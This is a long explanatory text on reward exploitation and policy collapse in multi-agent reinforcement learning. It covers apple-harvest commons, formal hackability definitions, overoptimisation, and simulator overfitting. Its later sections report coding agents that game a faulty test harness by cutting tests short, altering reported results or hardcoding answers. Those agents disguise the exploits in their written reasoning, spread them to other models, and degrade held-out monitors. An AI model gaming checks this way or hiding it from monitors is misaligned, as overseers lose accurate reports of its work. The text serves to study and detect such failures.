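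An agent's own score is a poor guide to what the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. For n agents with returns Rᵢ in an episode of T steps, they are:

- Efficiency, the total reward per step: Σ Rᵢ / T
- Equality, which is 1 when all returns are the same: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σ Rᵢ)
- Sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards
- Peace, the average number of agents in play: (nT − total steps in time-out) / T

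For example, two agents with returns of 30 and 10 have an equality of 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If twelve agents hit one another 120 times in 1,000 steps, they lose 3,000 agent-steps, and peace falls from 12 to 9.

Sustainability is the most useful of the four measures for detecting depletion. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 500 if agents collect apples evenly throughout and about 250 if they strip the map by the halfway point. On a map that starts with few apples and regrows them slowly, efficiency would be low but sustainability would be near 500. Sustainability has to be read together with efficiency, because a group that finds a single apple at step 500 also scores 500.

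Training passed through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved almost at random and then gradually learned to seek out dense patches of apples. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its eventual peak. In the second phase, the agents harvested so well that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. In the third phase, from about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels.

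The random agents in the first phase collected more than twice as much as the agents in the second phase did in the same environment, which shows that a higher return was feasible. The agents therefore caused the depletion in the second phase. This also counts as policy collapse under the working definitions, although every agent had become more skilled. Restoring an early checkpoint would bring back the apples, but further training would probably lead to the same decline, because each agent still gains by harvesting faster.

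The recovery happened because agents learned to remove one another from the game, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were abundant. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. Without the beam, agents learned much less sustainable policies. The effect is like cutting the number of agents from six to four in the logistic model, except that the agents in this game don't need apples to live. The efficiency metric doesn't reflect the conflict, but the peace metric falls.

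Two further experiments suggest why restraint was hard to learn. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, so the algorithm could learn restraint. In another version, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of a territory, kept the apples there healthy and earned more than they did. In both experiments, the agent kept the benefit of its own restraint, whereas in an open commons other agents usually eat the apples that one agent leaves to regrow.

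### Later tests of the recovery

The recovery depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the three phases with DQN, but independent PPO agents reached the depleted state and stayed there, even with prolonged training and different settings. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), however, reports a recovery in a similar harvesting game. The apples at first ran out sooner as agents became efficient, then lasted longer until they were available for the full 500 steps.

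Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent experience. Once every agent is greedy, that experience contains no examples of a healthy commons, whereas DQN's replay buffer may still contain some. They did not test this by adding a buffer to PPO, and DQN differs from PPO in other ways, including how it explores.

PPO agents escaped the depleted state when they were trained on a different reward. To produce this reward, the system compares pairs of whole episodes by a group measure, such as efficiency, and trains a network to predict rewards for each agent's individual actions that agree with those comparisons. Because efficiency is the total number of apples collected, the escape also shows that the stuck agents could have earned more of their original reward.

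One version of the predictor assigned less value to eating an apple with no others around it, which is a way to protect regrowth. The other version showed no significant effect of this kind, but its agents also recovered, so a penalty for eating lone apples can't fully explain the recovery. All the results come from one game, with five runs per setting.

Human play can also show that an environment is feasible. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents exhausted the apples before step 250, while human groups typically finished the same episodes with apples left. Humans also sustained the supply in a harder version with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, but the researchers did not test the models in it. The human results are good evidence that the original environment was feasible if the models could see and do as much as the human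 players.

### Varying regrowth, punishment and reward in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot Cohort 68* (Parreño, Francis and colleagues, 2024), a small student project, illustrates how to vary the possible causes one at a time. The students had four weeks, as part of an AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact. They used a harvesting game from Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent test environments, and changed the regrowth rate, the agents' ability to punish one another with a beam, and the reward.

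In this game, the probability that an apple regrows depends on the number of apples within a radius of two squares, as *SocialJax* (2025) describes, and is zero when there are none. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), a patch recovers completely, given enough time, as long as one apple remains. Slow regrowth can therefore make a small harvest unavoidable, but a patch is lost completely only if the agents take its last apple.

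Parreño and colleagues tested trained agents at apple regrowth rates from 0.01 to 100 times the normal rate, running 15 episodes at each setting. Faster regrowth led to higher returns and fewer exhausted maps. At any slower rate, the standard agents used up nearly all the apples within 200 steps. The researchers suggest that the agents had never learned to spare the last apple and had only picked up habits that happened to work at the normal rate.

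Agents trained at half the normal regrowth rate handled scarcity worse than the standard agents, despite training under it. They may not have learned restraint because they stripped the map early in every episode and so rarely experienced the benefit of leaving apples to regrow. An equally plausible explanation, which the researchers offer, is that the agents were poorly trained in general.

To test the effect of punishment, they trained one population without the beam and also varied how long agents had to wait between shots. The population without the beam exhausted the apples on 10% to 20% of maps when regrowth was normal. This seems to conflict with the 2017 result that removing the beam made harvesting less sustainable. But weak agents may leave apples standing because they collect them slowly, like the random agents in the first phase of the earlier experiment.

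Some agents received an added reward for having apples in view, which was meant to encourage them to protect the apples. These agents exhausted the apples on more than 40% of maps in every environment, the worst result of any group. The researchers consider the test inconclusive because the added reward was small, and they propose increasing it.

In all three comparisons, the project counted a map as exhausted if the reward had not increased for 50 steps, which would also happen if agents stood idle among plenty of apples. The researchers recommend counting exhausted patches directly. They also say that most evaluations ended in depletion even in the environments where the agents had trained. The design is a sensible way to separate the three causes, but results from agents this weak do not show which one matters most.

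### A foraging world with unstable training

A run can look like starvation when food is not the problem, as in a project from November 2025. One developer describes it in two posts on the Boxing Bytes blog. The blog's home page, *Agents survive in a multi-agent harvest environment*, introduces the author as a student. In the first post, *Building a minimal multi agent society*, four agents lose 1 health point per step and die at zero. A meal restores 20 points, up to a maximum of 100. Agents must pick up food before they can eat it, and they can steal from one another. The only reward is −1 for dying.

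Each agent needs a meal every 20 steps, so the four together need 4/20 = 0.2 meals per step. An empty food tile regrows with probability 0.1 per step, which takes ten steps on average. If an agent picked up every meal the moment it appeared, two tiles would be just enough. In practice, food stays on its tile until an agent arrives. If that takes w steps on average, each tile provides 1/(10 + w) meals per step.

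| Average wait before pickup | Meals per tile per step | Tiles needed for four agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10 steps | 0.05 | 4 |
| 30 steps | 0.025 | 8 |

Travel also uses up health. Suppose an agent rests 15 steps from the food. A round trip takes 30 steps, plus one step to pick up each meal and one to eat it. Each meal restores enough health for 20 steps, so a 32-step trip for one meal loses health, while a 34-step trip for two meals gains it. The agent must therefore carry at least two meals per trip or stay close to the food. It also wastes food by eating too early, since a meal worth 20 points adds only 5 when the agent is at 95 health.

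The developer doesn't give the number of food tiles, so this calculation can't establish whether supply exceeded need. But the agents learned to survive during training, which shows that there was enough food. They also couldn't deplete it, because in this version tiles regrow regardless of how much the agents take. So neither a permanent shortage nor overharvesting explains why they later did badly.

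The agents repeatedly did badly, and runs with the same settings and random seeds rose and fell in very different ways. The developer first suspected PPO's entropy bonus. Once the agents survive, they can't improve the reward any further, so the algorithm can only gain by making the policy more random. That would eventually break the policy, and the agents would have to learn again. The developer rejected this explanation because the peaks in entropy did not coincide with the low scores. This counts against an immediate effect, but the damage might appear only after a delay, so repeating the runs with a smaller entropy bonus would have been a stronger test.

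The developer also noticed that agents waited until they were almost dead before rushing to eat. A possible reason is that an agent that eats at 5 health and survives earns the same reward as one that eats at 80, so agents learn to leave a margin only from occasional deaths.

The second post, *How to stabilize your runs in MARL*, reports that some of the measurements were wrong. The log of how long agents survived omitted agents that lasted the whole episode and counted some others twice because of a mistake at episode boundaries. A separate bug allowed a performance score to exceed its maximum of 1.

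The first error can make progress look like collapse. Suppose 90 of 100 agents survive a 1,000-step episode and ten die at step 200. The true average survival time is 920 steps, but a log that omits the survivors gives an average of 200. If the policy then improves until only one agent dies, at step 50, the true average rises to about 990 while the logged average falls to 50. The posts don't establish how much of the apparent instability came from such errors. A falling survival curve is weak evidence of any of the three failures until an engineer has checked the log against a few recorded episodes.

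The developer made three other changes. To find hidden sources of randomness, the developer went back to one environment on an ordinary processor with a deterministic policy and confirmed that runs were repeatable before scaling up. Random starting positions gave the agents more varied experience. The last change was to search over many reward settings while keeping the main performance metric fixed. One stable configuration used these values:

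| Event or condition | Reward setting |
|---|---|
| Collecting food | 1.0 |
| Eating | 0.63 |
| Holding food | 0.26 |
| Survival time, normalised | 0.14 |
| Current health, each step | 0.07 |
| Each step | −0.001 |
| Stealing | −0.46 |

With these rewards, agents consistently solved the task in under 25 million steps, without sudden collapses. Across the search, rewarding collecting and eating, and penalising theft, were associated with better performance, while the health reward added little. The result for theft is surprising because, in the first post, runs with more stealing had seemed to have more survivors, and the developer had suggested that stealing might help feed a starving agent. Both observations are correlations, and the faulty log may have distorted the earlier one.

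The stable runs show that the environment was feasible, so the real part of the instability was probably policy collapse under a reward that gave too little guidance. The account doesn't show which change fixed the instability, because the developer corrected the log, the seeding, the starting positions and the reward before presenting the final results. Running the original reward with the corrected log and random starts would show how much the new reward contributed.

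The new reward is also safe only because the food can't run out. It gives an agent 1 point for collecting food, whether or not the agent needs it, and more for keeping it. The developer plans to make the world more complex, and if regrowth then depended on how much food the agents left behind, the same reward would encourage them to strip the tiles and hoard.

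## How rewards come to be optimised against their purpose

Reward exploitation becomes possible when some unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the behaviour the designers intended. Suppose two foragers spend a simulated day of 100 steps in a field with plenty of food. Picking up an item earns 1 point, and dropping it has no penalty. A forager that has eaten ten items by dusk survives the night, and the designers want both to survive. They have already closed one loophole by giving a forager no reward for picking up an item it was the last to drop.

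Two foragers behaving as intended each take ten steps to find, pick up and eat an item. Together they earn 0.2 points per step, or 20 in a 100-step day, and both survive. They can earn more by standing side by side and passing a single item back and forth. The first drops it, the second picks it up and drops it, and the first picks it up again. These four steps earn 2 points, so the pair earns 0.5 per step, or 50 in a day, but neither eats and both starve.

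As in the earlier berry example, the reward reveals the real cause of what looks like a food shortage on a survival chart. Foragers behaving as intended in a field with only four items would earn 4 points, not 50.

The exploit also depends on when starvation takes effect. Here the foragers starve after the last reward of the day, so starving does not reduce their reward. If they died after 30 steps without food, passing the item without eating would earn only 15 points, and training would favour eating at least enough to stay alive.

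### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the mismatch that makes exploits possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

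J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. In the foraging example, let J₁ be the points earned, J₂ the number of survivors, π honest foraging and π′ passing. Passing earns more points than honest foraging (50 versus 20) but leaves fewer survivors (0 versus 2), so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table compares how much the owner values having each room cleaned with the reward the robot receives for cleaning it.

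| Worth of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reward for each | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher reward never goes with a lower total worth |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone earns more than the other two rooms but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen but are worth less |

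These answers assume that the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. If it can also choose rooms at random, even the first pair becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and does work worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 and does work worth 1.5 on average.

The main theorem generalises this. In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every small variation of that policy's action probabilities. A reward function is trivial if all the policies earn the same return under it, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. The set of all policies that choose actions based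 on the current state, possibly at random, contains an open set, so two reward functions can be unhackable on it only if at least one is trivial or both produce the same ranking. The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility.

The proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is linear in these counts, because it is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. If every small change to a policy is available and the two rewards rank policies differently, some change raises one return while lowering the other. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets, where every small change is available.

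Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues argued that they always allow an unhackable pair of rewards that are non-trivial and not equivalent, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, two non-trivial rewards must rank them either the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes them hackable.

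The theorem concerns a single decision-maker. In a team, it applies to one learner at a time if the other agents' policies stay fixed and that learner observes the whole state.

Training on an imperfect reward does not always end badly. Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability counts reversals that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would earn little reward for doing something far more valuable, but it is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes.

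*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by the result of optimisation. The definition assumes a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward that correlates with it under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Passing therefore qualifies if the base policy is honest foraging, but not if it is aimless wandering that leaves both foragers to starve, because survival is then no lower than before. The working definitions used here compare passing with the best reachable outcome, so they class it as reward exploitation in both cases.

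### How a useful proxy stops working

Designers usually choose a reward because it tracks the objective on the behaviour they have seen, but this evidence can mislead them if the exploit is rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two with probability 49% each and one with probability 2%. Reward and quality are positively correlated across all three, yet the rare output has the highest reward mainly because of a flaw in the scoring.

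The same frequencies can describe foragers early in training that forage as intended on 49% of days, wander on another 49%, earning 4 points and starving, and pass an item back and forth on the remaining 2%. The correlation between reward and survival is then 0.74, which would reassure most engineers. The table shows what happens if an optimiser selects the day with the highest reward from several such days.

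| Days to choose from | Average reward of the chosen day | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 46.0 | 0.27 |

As selection increases, honest foraging first displaces wandering and survival improves, but then passing displaces honest foraging and survival falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word overoptimisation for the range in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward, which in this example begins after five days. Choosing among days is a crude substitute for training, but a learning algorithm also shifts probability towards whatever behaviour has earned the most reward.

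An imperfect reward need not produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking intact. If the foragers scored 5 extra points every day, the optimiser would still choose the same days. Errors are harmful when they are largest for the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good results. As the errors become more extreme, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

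*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was an early systematic test of flawed rewards. It used nine of them across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew.

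In one case, a car had to merge onto a highway. The objective included short commutes, but the reward was based on average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged the car, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stays on the ramp and the others travel at 30, the average is 27, even though the tenth car never finishes its commute.

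Pan and colleagues found that reward and objective were usually still positively correlated, even in fully trained agents that exploited the reward, so correlation is a poor safety check. But greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving with as few shots as possible generally scored better in the game as their networks grew, though some found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level. The researchers designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so the fact that five of them failed does not show how often ordinary rewards fail.

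The same separation appears in current language models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a reward that favoured surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the two averaged 1.02 and 0.03. Because the true reward never rose, the result doesn't by itself show that the model could have done better. Training the same model on the true reward would help test this.

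A model can score highly with bad answers without exploiting the reward. *PhysEvolve* (2026) examined a model that generated physics problems for itself and earned partial credit for near misses. On two types of problem, its average rewards were 0.664 and 0.787, but fewer than 7% of its answers were exactly right. It often answered that objects started at rest, or chose the middle value on a scale. If a scale has eleven equally likely values and credit falls from 1 by 0.1 for each step away from the correct value, always choosing the middle earns 0.73 on average.

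*PhysEvolve* describes this as exploiting the graded reward. If an exact answer earns the full 1 point, however, the working definitions class it as policy collapse, because the model would have earned more by solving the problems than it did from partial credit. The passing foragers, by contrast, earn more than they would by succeeding at the task.

### What a partner adds

The foragers' exploit is a reward cycle, a sequence of actions that yields reward and returns the environment to its starting state, so the agents can repeat it indefinitely. The designers' earlier fix prevents a lone forager from completing such a cycle. With two foragers, each resets the item for the other, so an engineer who tested either one alone would not find the loophole.

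A shared reward can make the cycle easier to discover. If both foragers receive a point whenever either picks up an item, a forager that drops an item beside its partner is rewarded when the partner picks it up. A single accidental pass can therefore reinforce dropping food beside the partner. With individual rewards, the first forager gains nothing until the partner drops the item for it to pick up again. If each forager drops an item beside the other in 5% of opportunities, a drop is followed by a return drop only once in 400.

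Individual rewards don't remove the exploit, though. Once both foragers have learned to pass, each earns 0.25 points per step, compared with 0.1 from foraging. Neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

Rewards can also lead agents to work together when their designers meant them to check one another. Suppose a packing robot and an inspecting robot each receive a point for every box that passes inspection. The inspector earns the most points by approving everything, and the packer then earns the most by sending empty boxes as fast as possible. They don't need to communicate or intend to cooperate, because each learns what earns it the most points. Later sections cover pricing programs that keep prices high in a similar way, and the finding in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) that coding agents can pick up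 exploits from one another.

### Fitting one simulated partner

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward if it trains with an unrealistic partner. Suppose the agent is rewarded for eating, and a simulated partner hands its food to anyone who stands beside it. The agent can get plenty to eat by waiting there. If a human who keeps their own food replaces the simulated partner, waiting no longer gets the agent any food.

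A partner is part of the learner's environment, so an unrealistic partner amounts to a faulty model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a pair of world models exploitable if one policy does better than another under the first model and worse under the second. This is the same kind of reversal that defines a hackable pair of rewards, except that the environment changes and the reward stays fixed. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees a useful exception for rewards, but not for world models.

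*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows the effect in agents that use software tools to help a user simulated by a language model. The researchers trained one agent with a predictable user (temperature 0.1) and another with a more varied one (temperature 1.0). The first agent earned more reward and improved faster, but its actual competence declined as it adapted to the simulator's quirks. Choosing between the agents by their reward curves alone would have meant keeping the wrong one. Only the temperature differed, so the comparison is good evidence that a predictable partner contributed to the problem, though it covers only two settings.

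Simulated users can be too easy to please. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), they may agree with an agent's mistakes, so the agent learns to win their approval instead of completing the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that models trained on simulated feedback can also learn targeted manipulation and deception.

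In simulator collapse, the policy narrows to the few behaviours that suit one simulator's most typical responses and loses alternatives that it would need with other partners. With those partners, reward and outcome are both low, so the failure is policy collapse under the working definitions. However, it is easily mistaken for a flaw in the reward function because reward is high in the training log.

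A gap in the data can cause such an error even when a simulator looks accurate. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from 10,000 recorded data points of a robot walking, none of which was a fall. The single-network versions predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 physics tests. The simulators matched held-out recordings well, but those recordings contained no information about failure. A simulated user built only from successful conversations would probably have the same weakness.

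Real learning partners can cause overfitting too. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained by competing with each other. The trained policy won 73.5% of games against a randomly moving opponent after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6% after 12,000. The win rate between the two learners stayed near 50% throughout, because each kept adapting to the other.

The paper attributes this to a Nash equilibrium between two overspecialised policies, but that can't be quite right if one side's win is the other's loss. In such a game, a player at equilibrium does at least as well against a random opponent as against its equilibrium opponent. More likely, the agents had adapted to each other without reaching an equilibrium of the full game.

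### Exploits in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced clever strategies and exploits of the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned a visibility reward. No agent was rewarded for touching objects.

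The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, they began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders were locking the ramps away. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

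*Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's web article about the project, acknowledges that the researchers hadn't known the environment allowed some of these strategies. The table lists two ordinary uses of tools, followed by four surprising behaviours from the experiment that were listed by Packt Hub, a technology site.

| Behaviour | How it worked | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Building shelters | Hiders moved boxes together and locked them | Not rewarded directly, but welcome |
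| Climbing in | Seekers used a ramp to get over a wall | Not rewarded directly, but welcome |
| Box surfing | A seeker on top of a box held it and pushed itself along, which moved the box too | No |
| Endless running | A hider took a box and kept running with it | No |
| Removing ramps | Hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area | No |
| Launching | A seeker ran at a ramp against a wall and flew upwards | No |

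Box surfing worked because agents could apply force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. In rare cases, agents ran endlessly when the reward included no penalty for leaving the play area. The published version deducted 10 points for leaving, far more than the 1 point at stake in any step. Pan and colleagues cite the running as an example of reward hacking.

Box surfing is harder to classify. If the objective was for seekers to find hiders, they achieved it without failure. If the designers also wanted movement to follow plausible physics, the seekers violated part of the objective that the reward left out. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid, which supports the second reading. Designers can avoid such disputes by writing down the constraints before training.

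Surfing also appeared long after the other strategies. Researchers who stopped training at 110 million episodes would have seen the ramp defence and might have concluded that no new strategies would emerge. The hiders had an incentive to counter surfing because it reduced their reward, although small teams of hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. By contrast, when two foragers pass food back and forth, neither loses reward, so neither has an incentive to stop.

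### Ingenuity, dilemmas and wrong goals

Unexpected behaviour and bad outcomes can both occur without reward exploitation. The table compares six invented days in the field, each with an objective of two survivors.

| Behaviour | Reward pays for | Points | Survivors | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest foraging | Picking up | 20 | 2 | Success |
| Passing one item | Picking up | 50 | 0 | Reward exploitation |
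| Honest foraging with only four items | Picking up | 4 | 0 | Environment-induced failure |
| Carrying food in relay | Picking up | 40 | 2 | Success |
| Racing for food that regrows | Eating | 12 | 0 | Social dilemma |
| Collecting red pebbles | Eating | 0 | 0 | Wrong goal |

In the relay, one forager gathers food from distant bushes and leaves it halfway. The other carries it to a place where both can eat. Every item earns 2 points because each forager picks it up once. The designers may not have expected this, and it doubles the reward, but both foragers eat ten items and survive, so passing food is not an exploit in itself. The relay may still be a step towards one, since further training would favour skipping the meals and earning 50 points.

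The race is a social dilemma like the apple commons described earlier, and the reward correctly counts each forager's meals. If one forager eats faster while the other holds back, it might get 11 items instead of 10 and leave its partner with 5. When both eat faster, they get only 12 items between them and starve. They also lose reward, unlike the passing foragers. A low reward therefore helps to distinguish a dilemma from an exploit, although the working definitions still class the dilemma as policy collapse.

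Whether the rewards in a dilemma are correct depends on whose objective counts. If each forager belongs to a different owner who cares only about that forager, both rewards are correct. If one designer wants both foragers to survive, each individual reward leaves out half the objective. When only one forager eats faster, its own reward rises from 10 to 11 while the total falls from 20 to 16, so its reward and the group total form a hackable pair.

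The pebble collectors have learned the wrong goal from the right reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose all the food during training was red and nothing else was. The foragers learned to approach red things, which always led them to food. In a new field, the food is green and the pebbles are red, so they collect pebbles and earn no reward. A held-out survival metric would not have revealed the problem in the original fields, because seeking food and seeking red things led to the same behaviour there, and only a field where the two differ could have exposed it.

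Under the working definitions, this is policy collapse in the new field, even though the network hasn't changed. Further training there could correct it, because the agent gets a reward for eating green food but not for collecting pebbles.

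## Detecting reward exploitation during training

The basic test for reward exploitation is to compare the training reward with a held-out metric throughout a run. If the reward rises while the metric stays flat or falls, the agents are probably earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. If both fall, policy collapse or a change in the environment is more likely. The foragers that pass one item back and forth would be easy to detect this way, but most real exploits are harder to spot.

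### Limits of the basic test

Noise can hide an exploit in its early stages. Suppose a team succeeds in 80% of episodes and an exploit lowers the true rate to 75%. If the engineer runs 100 test episodes at each of two checkpoints, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, so the decline could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 1,000 episodes per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the decline is usually detectable. Small samples can also make a slowly rising metric look flat.

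An engineer who measures the metric every 25 training steps may also learn of an exploit 25 steps late, and averaging several readings to reduce noise adds to the delay.

A metric can have its own flaws. If it shares a sensor with the reward, agents that fool the sensor raise both. Engineers can also make a metric less reliable by using it to choose between runs. If 20 teams each have a true success rate of 50% and an engineer tests each on 100 episodes, the best measured rate will be about 59%. Picking that team brings no improvement, and its measured rate overstates its true rate.

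A metric can become less accurate during training even when it is kept out of the reward. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports preliminary experiments with two ways of monitoring a language model. One uses a second language model as the monitor, and the other uses a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in the monitored model's internal activity. Training against either one sometimes made the other less accurate. The post recommends having a specific reason to believe that a held-out measure will stay accurate during training.

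### A strict evaluator used only for auditing

Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke University included a held-out metric in an experiment on coding agents, published in September 2026. They trained four open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, to solve hard programming problems. Training lasted 500 steps and used 1,461 problems, with another 163 held out for testing.

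The reward came mainly from a faulty test harness that didn't separate the submitted code from the grading, so a program could interfere with its own grade. The researchers tracked three known ways of doing this: cutting the tests short, defeating the comparison of answers and altering the reported results. A second, strict evaluator, which never contributed to the reward, blocked all three by running each solution in isolation on the same test inputs and comparing the answers as plain text.

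In some runs, the models learned about the faults from instructions that described the exploits. In others, the instructions didn't mention exploits, but the models had already trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that explained them and described their use as misaligned.

When the instructions described the exploits, the pass rate on the faulty harness rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common, but didn't prevent them. The models that had read the documents also began to pass the faulty harness more often than the strict evaluator, and the three known exploits accounted for most of the difference.

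The reward in this experiment could also have made a model appear to exploit the tests when it had not. A model earned up to 1 point for laying out its reasoning in the right format and another 4 if its program passed the tests. A model that learned only the format could therefore raise its reward from 0 to 1 while its strict pass rate stayed at zero. Plotting the two parts of the reward separately shows whether an increase came from the format or from passing the tests.

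The strict evaluator had a weakness too. On some problems, the two Qwen models passed it mainly by writing the expected test answers into their programs. These programs passed both evaluators because both used the same test inputs. Testing on inputs the model had never seen would catch most such programs.

### Confirming a hack

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it met three conditions:

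- An automatic check finds one of the three known exploits in the code.
- The submission passes the faulty harness.
- The submission fails the strict evaluator.

Inspecting the code is not enough, because the exploit may never run, may have no effect, or may accompany a correct solution that would have passed anyway. The gap between the evaluators is not enough either, because the strict evaluator may reject a submission for an unrelated reason. The table applies the criterion to six invented submissions.

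| Submission | Known exploit in code | Faulty harness | Strict evaluator | Confirmed hack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | No | Pass | Pass | No |
| Correct solution with an exploit it doesn't need | Yes | Pass | Pass | No |
| Correct solution that runs out of time in isolation | No | Pass | Fail | No |
| Wrong solution with a working exploit | Yes | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Expected answers written into the program | No | Pass | Pass | No |
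| Wrong solution with an unknown exploit | No | Pass | Fail | No |

The last two submissions cheat, but the criterion doesn't count them as hacks. It misses some hacks in order to keep false positives low. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions that the criterion had labelled as hacks and agreed with every label, which suggests an error rate below about 1%. The sample covered only two of the three exploits and included only submissions labelled as hacks, so it can't show how many hacks the criterion missed.

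Reading the models' written reasoning would have missed many more. Hu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the reasoning with the code in each confirmed hack from the models that had read the documents. Claude judged that the reasoning hid or disguised the exploit in about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks and in nearly all of those by the other two models, Llama and Gemma. A human annotator independently labelled 150 of the Qwen cases and agreed with Claude on 93% of them.

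### Spread to other agents

Exploits also spread to agents that had never trained on the faulty harness. Hu and colleagues gave each of these clean agents three, five or ten passing submissions that a trained agent had written for other problems, and told it that each had passed the automated grader. The clean agent then made one attempt at a new problem. The table shows the share of attempts that were confirmed hacks for seven of the 14 models they tested.

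| Clean agent | Three examples from Qwen | Ten examples from Qwen | Ten examples from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

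Some of the most capable models copied exploits most often, although the trained agents that produced them were much smaller. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen agent's exploit spread more easily because it looked like ordinary supporting code, while Gemma's had no apparent connection to the problem. When the examples came from control agents that had only read the documents or only trained on the faulty harness, the share of hacks never exceeded 2.1%.

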